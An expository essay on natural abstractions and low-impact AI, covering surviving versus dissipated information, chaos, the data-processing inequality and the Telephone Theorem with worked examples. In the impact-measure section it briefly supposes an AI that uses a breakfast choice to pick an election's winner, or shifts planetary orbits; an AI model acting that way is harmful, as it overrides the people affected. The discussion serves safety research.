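# Predictable and dissipated consequences of actions as a basis for an agent's abstractions

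## What an action changes, and which changes can be predicted

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. A street map shows the layout of a city but leaves out the potholes. The temperature of a gas gives the average energy of its molecules but not the position of each one. Any animal, person or machine that plans has to work from summaries like these, but which ones it should have is not obvious.

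One proposal is that an agent's abstractions should consist of quantities that still carry a usable trace of what the agent did. When someone opens a heater valve, the room gets warmer, and a thermometer will show this for hours. The temperature carries surviving information, which is information about an earlier state or action that an observer can still read from a later or distant variable, at a stated precision and time horizon. Opening the valve also changes the path of every air molecule in the room, but within moments nobody could say how any of them would have moved otherwise. The altered paths are a dissipated consequence, an effect that a given observer can no longer predict or read off, although it may persist in the full physical detail.

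The idea is attractive because nobody would have to pick the variables. If noise wipes out all but a few effects of any action, those few form a short list of outcomes, and one could define goals and power in terms of that list. But the words "usable" and "given observer" raise a doubt, because the list seems to depend on a precision, a time horizon and perhaps a set of interests. The theorems, physical examples and objections bear on whether the physics of a system fixes these too or somebody has to supply them.

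### Why a plan cannot run on microstates

The terms microstate, macrostate and coarse-graining come from statistical physics. A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level of detail in use. A macrostate is a set of microstates that a coarser description treats as the same, and a coarse-graining is the function that maps each microstate to its macrostate. For a roll of a red die and a blue die, "red 2, blue 5" is one of 36 microstates, "the total is seven" is a macrostate containing six of them, and adding the two numbers is the coarse-graining.

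If an agent lists the outcomes of its actions as microstates, the list will be astronomically long and will not distinguish small actions from large ones. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes this problem in designing a penalty for AI systems that change the world too much. The penalty compares the futures in which someone switches the system on with those in which it stays off. Any complete world either contains the running system or does not, so every world has probability zero in one of the two cases, and the two sets of futures have no outcome in common. The same result holds whether the action is lifting a finger or flooding a valley.

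Their remedy is a coarse-graining built from millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all of them count as the same. The list cannot include the system's own electricity consumption, which shows directly whether the system is running, but it can include the whole county's consumption if the system's share is indistinguishable from noise. The designers still choose the variables by hand, whereas the survival proposal would generate the list from that last criterion, whether an effect can be distinguished from noise.

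There are also too many microstates to fit inside an agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that the standard theories of rational agency put the agent outside its environment and require it to be larger than that environment, whereas real agents are small parts of the world they model. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who has written much of the work on this subject, argued in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) that because the agent's map is smaller than the territory, it has to leave things out, except where some symmetry allows a perfect compression. Yet the agent must still be able to use the map to predict the results of acts it will never perform, such as dropping this apple on that table. It therefore has to keep the information that is relevant to the results of its options.

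### From chosen questions to distant traces

Wentworth took the idea from statistical mechanics, the only field he knew of that measures abstraction without requiring sharp boundaries, and particularly from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recast statistical mechanics as a theory of inference from limited information. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), Wentworth proposed starting with a detailed model and a set of questions, then keeping exactly the information needed to answer them. He immediately saw the problem that if one can choose whatever questions a map happens to answer, anything counts as an abstract map of anything.

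*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, written soon after, replaced the chosen questions with the requirement that a summary keep what is relevant to things far away and drop the rest. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages on the chip affect things more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. In symbols, f(X) is a good summary of X if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every far-away variable Y. "Far away" can also mean distant in time. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth gives the example of a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls. Chaos (the exponential growth of small differences) destroys all usable information about the balls except their total energy, their number and the volume of the box.

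A commenter on the 2019 post objected that how one compresses information depends on what one wants. Music formats exploit the limits of human hearing, and an agent that wanted DNA strings with a prime checksum would need to know which strings have one, even though that information is useless to everyone else. Wentworth replied that this is true but matters less than it seems, because some information serves a far wider variety of goals than other information. His reply relies on how many goals a summary serves, which is a different standard from whether the information survives. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he linked the two by arguing that most of a large world is far from any given agent, so most goals concern faraway things, which an agent can affect only through information that survives. If the link holds, it applies to typical goals and guarantees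 nothing for an agent whose interests are local or unusual.

This is still a small field. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates between one and ten full-time workers.

### Measuring a trace in bits

Measuring how much of a trace is left requires information theory. The definitions below are standard, with logarithms to base 2, so the unit is the bit.

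The entropy of a variable, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.58 bits, and a two-headed coin 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the two are the same. If P describes a two-headed coin and Q a fair one, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, but D(Q‖P) is infinite because the fair coin can land tails and the two-headed coin can't. Stated exactly, Armstrong and Levinstein's difficulty is that the divergence between futures with no microstate in common is infinite, whatever the act. Coarse-graining can reduce it to a finite number that differs from act to act.

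Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2016, defines it as the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For variables with finite entropy, this equals H(X) − H(X | Y). If you see the top face of a die, you learn all 2.58 bits about the bottom face, because opposite faces add up to seven, but you learn nothing about a second die.

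A Markov chain X → Y → Z is a sequence in which Z depends on X only through Y. For example, a photocopy of a photocopy depends on the original only through the first copy.

A channel is any rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns an input into an output. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution achieves. A dial with four settings, each of which lights its own lamp, has a capacity of 2 bits, even if no one ever touches it and it transmits 0 bits. Capacity therefore measures what an agent could convey or bring about, regardless of what it does, which is why empowerment, a later measure of power, builds on it.

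### Later steps cannot add information about the start

The result on which most of the theory rests is the data-processing inequality. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof takes a few lines. Write the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z | Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y | Z).

Given Y, Z provides no further information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

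Let X be an action, Y the state of the world a minute later and Z the state an hour later. Z holds no more information about X than Y does, however it is analyzed. The same limit applies to coarse-graining, so a macrostate never holds more information about the action than the microstate it summarizes.

The inequality applies to the whole state, not to each variable separately. A thermometer reading gives little information about the valve after ten seconds and much more after twenty minutes, because the information was in the valve and the radiator and took time to reach the air. The inequality also allows steps that lose no information, which are those that send different states to different states, as the laws of classical mechanics do for an isolated system. In the interview, Wentworth therefore says the loss occurs between the system's state and someone's observations, because many states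 produce the same reading on a ruler. For such a system, "dissipated" always means dissipated for an observer with limited precision.

### Influenced, predictable, both or neither

Whether an action changes a variable doesn't determine whether that variable can be predicted. The table sorts four later variables by whether an action changes them and by how uncertain an ordinary, well-equipped observer is about them before and after learning which action the agent took.

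| Later variable | Does the action change it? | Uncertainty, action unknown | Uncertainty, action known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a room an hour after someone sets the heater | yes | high | low |
| Weather weeks after a wingbeat | yes | high | high |
| Position of Jupiter next year | not noticeably | low | low |
| A flare tomorrow on a star 100 light-years away | no | high | high |

The mutual information between action and outcome is the third column minus the fourth, and it is nonzero only for the room. The weather and the flare have the same entries, even though the wingbeat does change the later weather and no signal from Earth can reach the star by tomorrow. The core of the proposal is to treat these two cases alike, because the physical difference between them doesn't help someone decide what to do.

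Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, also hold that a measure of impact should count only what the agent could predict. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, or delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, but the agent can't predict these effects, so the measure would exclude them. In a similar case from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which swings a very close election. They class the breakfast as low impact because many other small things might have had the same effect. But this classification depends on what the AI can predict, because an AI that knew how apricots affect this voter could use the same breakfast to choose the winner.

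A variable is predictable if an observer's uncertainty about it is low. It is controllable, in the sense used here, if the choice of action shifts its probabilities. Jupiter's position is predictable but not controllable. The mutual information I(X;Y) between an action X and a variable Y can never exceed the variable's entropy H(Y), which is zero when its value is certain in advance, so no action can shift the probabilities of such a variable. An agent still has reason to include Jupiter's position in its model, because it can use that information when planning.

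Setting a variable is also different from observing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* therefore gives two criteria for a good summary, one for prediction and one for planning. The planning criterion requires that interventions which agree on the summary also agree in their far-off effects. For example, if the Los Angeles end of a road trip depends only on reaching the highway by noon, every route through San Francisco that gets there by noon has the same effect on it.

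A variable's place in the table can change with the time horizon. Naiff and Goel describe a thought experiment in which an AI's actions leave the Earth very slightly off balance, and the AI can estimate that the planets' orbits will deviate significantly within a billion years. On that horizon, the orbits are both influenced and predictable. Measured by displaced mass, this deviation would also far exceed the effect of killing every human being, so an effect can last and still be the wrong thing to count.

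### A valve and a puff of air

The later calculations use a small model in which an agent sets two bits at step 0 and then leaves them alone. One bit is the position of a heater valve, open or closed. The other is the direction of a puff of air, left or right. At each step, the valve flips by accident with probability 0.001 and the puff with probability 0.1. All flips are independent of one another and of the agent's choices. Each bit therefore passes at every step through what information theory calls a binary symmetric channel, which inverts its input with a fixed probability and otherwise copies it.

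The microstate is the pair of bits, so there are four microstates. The sequence of pairs is a Markov chain because each pair depends on the past only through the previous pair. A coarse-graining can keep only the valve's state, only the puff's direction, or only whether the two match, counting open with left and closed with right as matches. The flip probability is a simplified representation of how real air swirls and disperses.

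At step 0 the agent sets both bits exactly, and both are equally consequences of its action. The bits differ only in how often accidents affect them.

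## How chaos and noise make consequences unpredictable

The valve-and-puff model simply assumes that accidents scramble the direction of the puff. In a real room, air molecules scramble it by colliding with one another, and the collisions need not be random. Wentworth uses billiards to explain how this happens.

### An aiming error on a billiard table

Suppose an evenly spaced row of balls lies on a frictionless table, and the balls bounce off one another without losing energy. A player shoots the first ball along the row, but the aim is off by a small angle Δθ. Each ball has radius R and crosses a gap of length L before it touches the next, by which time it is about LΔθ off to one side. The centers of two touching balls are 2R apart, so the line between them tilts by about LΔθ/2R, and the struck ball moves off along that line. Its angular error is therefore

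Δθ₁ ≈ (L/2R) Δθ.

The same geometry applies at the next ball, so after n collisions the error is about (L/2R)ⁿ Δθ. With L = 30 cm and R = 3 cm, each collision multiplies the error by 5. An initial error of a millionth of a radian, equivalent to a millimeter at a distance of a kilometer, grows to about 0.4 radians after eight collisions, enough to miss the next ball. A player who aims a thousand times more precisely gains only about four more collisions.

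The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of this growth, so an error grows roughly as e^(λn) over n collisions. Here λ = ln 5, which is about 1.6 per collision, or 2.3 bits in base 2. A player who controls the angle to one part in a million starts with about 20 bits of precision and loses the last of them between the eighth and ninth collisions.

Exponentially growing errors alone do not make a system chaotic. If a savings account grows by 10% a year, an error in the opening balance grows at the same rate, so it stays the same percentage of the total and the forecast remains useful. In a chaotic system the possible states are confined, so a group of neighboring states stretches and folds back over itself until its members are scattered throughout the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) treats this stretching and folding as a plausible necessary condition for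 chaos, but reports that there is no agreed definition and that the proposed ones have counterexamples.

No pinball player can start with perfect aim. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, follows a ball bouncing between three disks, where the error grows about fivefold per bounce. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom exceeds the radius of a disk after 12 bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further. Good players mostly keep the ball out of the part of the board with the disks. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes for the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows to make the next object hit unpredictable. They got about 25 for bumper cars and 8 for billiard balls that roll a meter between collisions. For air molecules, quantum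 uncertainty dominates within a single collision.

### What "dissipated" means exactly

The billiards calculation follows two nearby shots as they separate. One can also follow a whole set of possible starting states, such as every shot that a player would describe as "straight". Chaos stretches this set into ever finer threads until it runs through all the states the system can reach, as a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. Mathematicians call this mixing. For any macrostates A and B,

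P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows.

In the limit of long times, knowing the earlier macrostate doesn't change the odds of any later one, and the mutual information between them falls to zero. Werndl (2009), in *What are the new implications of chaos for unpredictability?*, defines chaos through mixing and concludes that all sufficiently distant past events are approximately irrelevant to the probability of a present one.

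In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park considers a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil a month before a tornado in Texas. If the butterfly had stayed still and everything else had been the same, the weather would have taken another course, very probably without this tornado, since tornadoes are rare at any given place and time. So the tornado depends on the flap. Yet its probability is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps, even for someone who knows the exact state of everything except the butterfly.

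An event A has dissipated for a given observer when P(B | A) ≈ P(B | not A) for every later macrostate B the observer can distinguish, but small changes in how A happened would have changed which macrostate occurred. The second condition excludes events with no influence at all, such as a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down. Park calls the tornado insensitive to the sneeze but hypersensitive to the butterfly's flap.

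### Unreadable without being destroyed

The player's forecast fails even though the billiard table, as an isolated classical system, loses no information. Reversing every velocity exactly would send the balls back to the original row.

A measurement gives only the first few of an angle's infinitely many digits. As the collisions go on, later and later digits determine where the balls go. In a simpler model, the state is a row of digits that runs endlessly in both directions, and an observer sees six of them through a window. At each step the whole row slides one place to the left. No digit disappears, and sliding the row back restores the original state. But after six steps, the six known digits have moved out of view, and the window contains only digits the observer had never seen.

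Real collisions also combine the known digits with unknown ones. Wentworth illustrates this with someone who flips two coins in secret and announces only that they landed the same way. A listener learns one bit about how the coins are related but nothing about how either one landed. Similarly, an observer who knew the opening shot still knows a great deal about the later microstate, but only as correlations among details that no instrument can measure.

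### Noise, ignorance and secret codes

Outside noise can also erase the trace of an action, with or without chaos. On a real billiard table, the uneven cloth and the air above it add small errors that later collisions multiply. In the valve-and-puff model, random flips erase the trace without chaos. Similarly, when two people talk, the air between them carries the large vibrations that make up speech, but the motions of single molecules in the speaker's throat are lost.

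Ignorance of the environment is enough to make consequences unpredictable, even without chaos. The two coins show this if one stands for a system and the other for its environment. Hearing that they match gives a listener 1 bit of information about the first coin if the listener has seen the second, and 0 bits otherwise.

Wentworth's last route is computational. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin flips. The existence of such generators is an unproved assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Suppose someone expands a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string, then encrypts a million random bits by flipping each bit where the string has a 1. The encrypted text still has at least 999,744 bits of mutual information with the original, but no feasible computation can extract it without the seed. If surviving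 information means information that an observer can read, mutual information overestimates it here, and the definition has to account for the observer's computing power. Prediction may have even stricter limits. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future would be unknowable even to a being with complete knowledge of the present.

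### What the collisions leave alone

Each collision passes energy from one ball to another but leaves the total unchanged, so a 1% error in an estimate of the total energy is still 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table also stay constant, but total momentum changes because the walls push back on the balls. Once chaos has made the individual positions and velocities unpredictable, the best available forecast treats every microstate with the right energy, number of balls and table size as equally likely.

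If the balls are the atoms of a gas in a box, these three quantities are enough to calculate its temperature and pressure. An ideal gas of N single atoms with energy E and volume V has temperature T = 2E/(3Nk), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and pressure p = 2E/(3V).

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a later restatement of the argument, explains why such quantities are exceptional. Suppose a function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and a coin flip determined the output for each possible input. An observer who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits is left with 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, almost exactly half of which give the output 1. The observer therefore has less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output, despite knowing 99.995% of the input. Almost all functions are like this, but a majority vote is an exception.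 If the bits are random, the 999,950 known ones settle the vote about 96% of the time. The position of one ball after many collisions behaves like the random function. Total energy behaves like the vote because it is a sum in which no single term counts for much.

On this account, even a superintelligence would describe the gas by its energy, because its instruments would also have limited precision. The billiards figures support this for long horizons, since an enormous gain in precision extends prediction by only a few collisions. Over the first few collisions, though, an observer with more precise instruments can predict more quantities.

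None of this proves that the summary will be short. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and Wentworth points out that a summary only ten million variables shorter than the full description would be useless. He treats the actual size as an empirical question. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he states as an empirical finding that the world can be divided into chunks with small summaries, and adds that science could hardly work otherwise. The success of science is good evidence about the systems it has managed to describe, but those may be the easy ones. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the human brain as a harder case. Chaos seems possible there at every scale, and if each scale amplifies uncertainty from the one below, the details do not average out at any level. AI Impacts also grants that some behavior is clearly predictable, so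 this applies to at most part of what brains do.

### How far ahead better measurements reach

On the billiard table, an observer could in principle predict as far ahead as desired by measuring more precisely, at least until quantum uncertainty intervenes. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather is worse. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning. Forecasting errors for a cyclone double roughly every three days, but errors in the clouds within it grow faster, and errors in small eddies faster still. Suppose a forecasting model is good for seven days and its designers halve the size of its grid cells. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half of that, and so on, so the total never exceeds

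7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days,

however fine the grid. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow really have this property.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the initial conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, using the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. When they gave the same initial conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, so part of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, adjusted GraphCast itself instead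 of the initial conditions and obtained similar gains.

Palmer describes a test in which Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit, so the hindsight forecasts don't refute Lorenz. They do suggest that the two-week limit depends partly on what forecasters know at the start. Nobody has yet shown how to find initial conditions like those used in the hindsight forecasts in real time.

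### Large effects of small causes, and small things that last

Chaos can both erase small causes and turn them into storms, but whether it can turn something as small as a wingbeat into a storm is disputed. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly cannot cause a distant tornado, because molecular friction damps out so small a disturbance. Palmer, in *Butterfly effects*, replied that no rigorous proof exists either way and that large flows may be sensitive even to single molecules. A planner can ignore the flap whether the tornado is, in Park's terms, insensitive to it, as Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue, or hypersensitive to it, as Palmer thinks possible.

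But amplification doesn't always erase a trace. A tap on a bottle of supercooled water can freeze the whole bottle, and this is predictable because almost any disturbance sends the water into the same stable state. The trace disappears only when slightly different causes lead to widely different results, as they do on the billiard table.

Some microscopic details also last a very long time. The mutation behind sickle-cell disease changes one letter of DNA, and people have inherited it for thousands of years because cells copy it accurately. Written records last for similar reasons, and people can keep an object by locking it in a house. When a reader raised genes and locked doors as exceptions to the billiards picture, Wentworth answered that an abstraction may summarize a small part of a system, so a gene qualifies, as a temperature does. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction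 Hypothesis*, he also agreed that his framework replaces Jaynes's contrast between micro and macro with one between near and far.

The answer is consistent, but it means that much more information counts as surviving. A full one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, and someone may be able to read every one of them years later. That is a tiny fraction of what it would take to describe the disk's atoms, but far more than the three variables of a gas. Wentworth said that in a system with no small summary, every piece of information would stay relevant to every prediction. Where people, cells and machines actively preserve details, an agent that kept everything that survives would have far more variables than it could plan with.

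### Concepts that chaos does not supply

Many ordinary concepts don't fit the billiards picture. One commenter gave the example of a document about an ancient event that left almost no evidence. Even an expert historian might be unable to make anything in the future depend predictably on whether the document is accurate, yet everyone understands what it would mean for it to be accurate. The number of letters in the document does survive, but hardly anyone cares about it. The word "poisonous" is also hard to fit, because it applies to a substance sitting untouched in a box on the basis of what would happen if someone ate it. It also relies on a description detailed enough to show whether that person lives but too coarse to show which organs fail.

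Wentworth conceded that chaos in physical systems does not produce all human abstractions, but he maintained that the wider idea of summarizing the information relevant far away accounts for them. For example, "accurate" describes how well a model matches the world, so the system it summarizes includes physical objects, people's models, and their models of one another's models. He expected the same analysis to work there once someone spelled out all these layers, but he did not do so. Until someone does, the wider claim is much less secure than the one about gases, where the dynamics determine which quantities last and nobody has to decide first what counts as "far away".

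## What information survives many noisy steps

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) presents a general theorem meant to extend the result for a gas in a sealed box to any system in which influence passes through many intermediate stages. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. After one or two players, "dish" may have become "fish", but a listener can still make a good guess at the original word. By the end of a long line, the wording usually can't be recovered, though the length of the message may still be about right because players pass that on more reliably. Wentworth concluded that information is close to all-or-nothing over long distances, because anything the steps don't pass on almost perfectly is lost.

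### The theorem and its proof

Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain, where M₀ is the original message and each later M is a layer the message passes through. For example, M₀ could be the temperature of a toaster, and the layers could be shells of air farther and farther from it. For an agent, M₀ is the action and the layers are the states of the world at successive moments.

The mutual information Iₙ = I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits that layer n holds about the start, M₀. By the data-processing inequality, Iₙ never increases from one layer to the next. It also cannot be negative, so if I₀ is finite, Iₙ approaches a limit and the loss per step approaches zero.

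The rest of the theorem describes a step that loses nothing at all. Leon Lang worked out an exact version for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. In this version, Iₙ = Iₙ₊₁ if and only if there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and f(Mₙ) and g(Mₙ₊₁) each tell an observer as much about M₀ as the full layers do. Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. If the players always preserve the length of the message and scramble everything else, f and g both count letters. The two functions can also differ. The air near a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if the difference is predictable an observer can correct for it, so g can be "read the temperature and add the difference".

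To prove the theorem, suppose first that Iₙ = Iₙ₊₁.

1. The loss in one step equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), by the same identity that proves the data-processing inequality. Here the loss is zero, so for someone who knows Mₙ₊₁, learning Mₙ as well does not change the probabilities for M₀.
2. Because the chain is Markov, for someone who knows Mₙ, learning Mₙ₊₁ doesn't change them either.
3. Take any two values m and m′ that can occur together in the two layers. By steps 1 and 2, the probabilities for M₀ given both values equal those given either one alone, so P(M₀ | Mₙ = m) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = m′).
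4. Call the left side f(m) and the right side g(m′). Each is a whole probability distribution over the possible starts, and step 3 makes f(Mₙ) and g(Mₙ₊₁) equal with probability 1.
5. Nothing relevant is missing from f(Mₙ). Several values of Mₙ may give the same distribution, but someone who knows only the distribution would average over those values, and the average of identical distributions is the same distribution again. The same goes for g.

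Conversely, if such an f and g exist, then for any m and m′ that can occur together, P(M₀ | m) = P(M₀ | f(m)) = P(M₀ | g(m′)) = P(M₀ | m′). Once Mₙ₊₁ is known, learning Mₙ therefore gives no further information about M₀, so the step loses no information about M₀.

In most chains, the information lost at each step shrinks but never reaches zero. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, proved a version of the result for this case. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the distribution over starting states that an observer of layer n would calculate. As n grows, these distributions converge in probability, so moving one more layer away eventually barely changes the observer's beliefs about the starting state.

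### Is it a tautology?

A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics "pretty tautological". The probabilities of M₀ given Mₙ are by definition enough to guess M₀ from Mₙ, and a quantity that cannot go below zero cannot keep falling by the same amount. The commenter had hoped for quantities like the temperature of a gas or the length of a message and saw no general method for finding them.

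This is a fair description of the proof, which defines f as the best possible guess about the start. Wentworth values the theorem mainly for its use in calculation. A program that directly computes what information one region carries about a distant one has to sum over the possible states of all the variables in between, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Looking for functions that agree between neighboring layers means solving equations, which is still difficult but much more manageable.

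That advantage depends on f being reasonably simple, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In the appendix *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the theorem also holds for a chain that passes on all its information, where f has to distinguish every possible starting state. Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a fairly small summary. He later agreed that he had been overexcited and that the step from "deterministic constraint" to "small summary" came from his intuitions about physics.

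### The valve and the puff after many steps

The valve-and-puff model shows how quickly a trace can fade. Suppose the valve has probability x of being open at some step. It will be open at the next step if it is open now and does not flip, or if it is closed now and does, which gives a probability of

(1 − p)x + p(1 − x) = p + (1 − 2p)x.

Now compare an agent that opened the valve with one that closed it. When you subtract one probability from the other, the separate p cancels, so each step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2p. The gap starts at 1, and after n steps it is

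dₙ = (1 − 2p)ⁿ.

The bit then differs from its original setting with probability qₙ = (1 − dₙ)/2. If the agent was equally likely to choose either setting, the surviving information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability qₙ. For small gaps this is about 0.72 dₙ² bits, so the information fades faster than the gap.

| Steps | Gap for the puff (p = 0.1) | Bits left | Gap for the valve (p = 0.001) | Bits left |
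|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹⁷ | practically 0 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

After ten steps, someone who looks at the valve can guess its original position correctly 99% of the time, while someone who measures the puff can do so about 55% of the time. But the valve loses information along the same curve as the puff, about 111 times more slowly. After 1,000 steps it has about as little information left as the puff had after nine, and as the number of steps grows, the information left in both approaches zero.

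The model also never satisfies a deterministic constraint exactly. If the valve is open at step 100, the probability that it started open is 90.93%. If it is still open at step 101, the probability is 90.85%. The distributions over the starting state given the valve's position at consecutive steps always differ, whether or not the valve flips, and agree only in the limit, where both give 50%. The same appendix includes a warning about this because short summaries of the theorem tend to omit that a constraint may hold with probability zero at every finite stage.

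### How long is long enough?

An agent that kept only the information that survives forever would ignore the valve. This is a serious problem for the survival proposal. The same total loss also occurs in every other finite system where noise, acting at a fixed rate, can eventually turn any state into any other. Even the sealed box of gas is an idealization, since real walls leak heat.

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that most interesting abstractions belong to finite distances and times, whereas the theorem concerns infinite ones. Their example is a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away. The speed is irrelevant in another galaxy, where noise has washed it out, and by the heat death of the universe no information about the gear will matter anywhere. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that finite approximations had become a major focus of his work. Another reader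 had suggested asking how far each piece of information travels, in orders of magnitude, since someone who walks away from a picture keeps losing detail.

In the model, an agent that plans one step ahead has reason to track both bits. If it plans ten steps ahead, only the valve is worth tracking, and at ten thousand steps neither bit is. The flip probabilities determine how long each trace lasts, but not how far ahead the agent should plan.

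The choice of horizon matters less when the decay rates are far apart. Suppose a better valve flips only once in a million steps. Together, the two bits hold roughly 1.01 bits of information about the action after ten steps and 0.99 after a thousand, so any horizon in that range picks out the valve alone. With the original valve, however, the total falls from 0.93 bits at step 10 to 0.56 at step 100 and 0.013 at step 1,000.

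Chan, Lang and Jenner propose looking for plateaus of this kind, and in an appendix they sketch a result that guarantees small ones. Take n variables that jointly carry information about a target Y, and remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. With a thousand variables and a one-bit target, that is 0.001 bits. At that step, the remaining variables would keep almost all their information about Y whichever one was removed. But the guaranteed plateau may be only one step wide, and the information left on it may be zero. Whether a real system has long, useful plateaus depends on its decay rates.

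### Copies of copies

Information can also last indefinitely when every step is noisy. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each piece, throw the old pieces away, and repeat. Each cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, say 1 millimeter.

If there were only one string in each generation, the errors would pile up, and after 100 generations the typical error would be 10 millimeters. With doubling, the average length of all the strings is far more reliable. The two errors in the first generation contribute σ²/2 to the variance of the average, the four new errors in the second generation contribute σ²/4, and so on. After n generations the variance is

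σ²(½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

This never exceeds σ², so the average length in even the most distant generation is as good an estimate of the original length as a single fresh copy. If the original lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters, the first generation contains about 3.8 bits of information about the original, and no later generation contains less than 3.3. A single line of copies would contain only 0.5 bits after 100 generations and 0.007 after 10,000.

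The averages of neighboring generations are never exactly equal, but they get closer over time. Between generations 10 and 11 they typically differ by about 0.02 millimeters. Wentworth suspected that every constraint which becomes exact only in the limit works roughly like this, by averaging many independent errors. There are exceptions. If the valve's flip probability started at 0.001 and halved at each step, the gap between the two settings would never fall below 0.996, and the valve would keep about 0.98 bits forever without any averaging. But real valves don't keep getting more reliable, and copying is common in nature and human activity, so averaging may well be the usual way in practice.

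Copying takes material, though, and 100 generations of doubling would require about 10³⁰ strings. If the copier stops doubling at 1,024 strings and then replaces each string with one copy, every generation adds σ²/1,024 to the variance of the average. The variance doubles after roughly a thousand generations and keeps growing. A finite number of copies can therefore make the trace last far longer, but not indefinitely.

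### What a layer has to contain

A reader argued that information doesn't have to be present at every stage to reach the end, since in everyday life it often seems to vanish and then come back. For example, if you don't catch what a friend says, you can ask about it a month later. Someone may also have an insight, forget it, have it again and put it in a book.

As with the thermometer that responds late to the heater valve, the information was somewhere else in the meantime. During the month when you don't know what your friend said, your friend may remember it, so the layer for that month has to include your friend's memory. Wentworth defines the layers as Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that each separate two parts of a system. If you know the values of the variables in a blanket, neither part gives you any further information about the other. For a box that someone closes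 and later opens, the blanket consists of the walls throughout that time and the contents at the moments of closing and opening.

If the layers are complete, the objection doesn't apply to the theorem, but the theorem is also less informative about any particular agent. A fact that only one stranger remembers counts as surviving, even though hardly anyone could find it out. Which information survives also depends partly on what agents do to preserve it.

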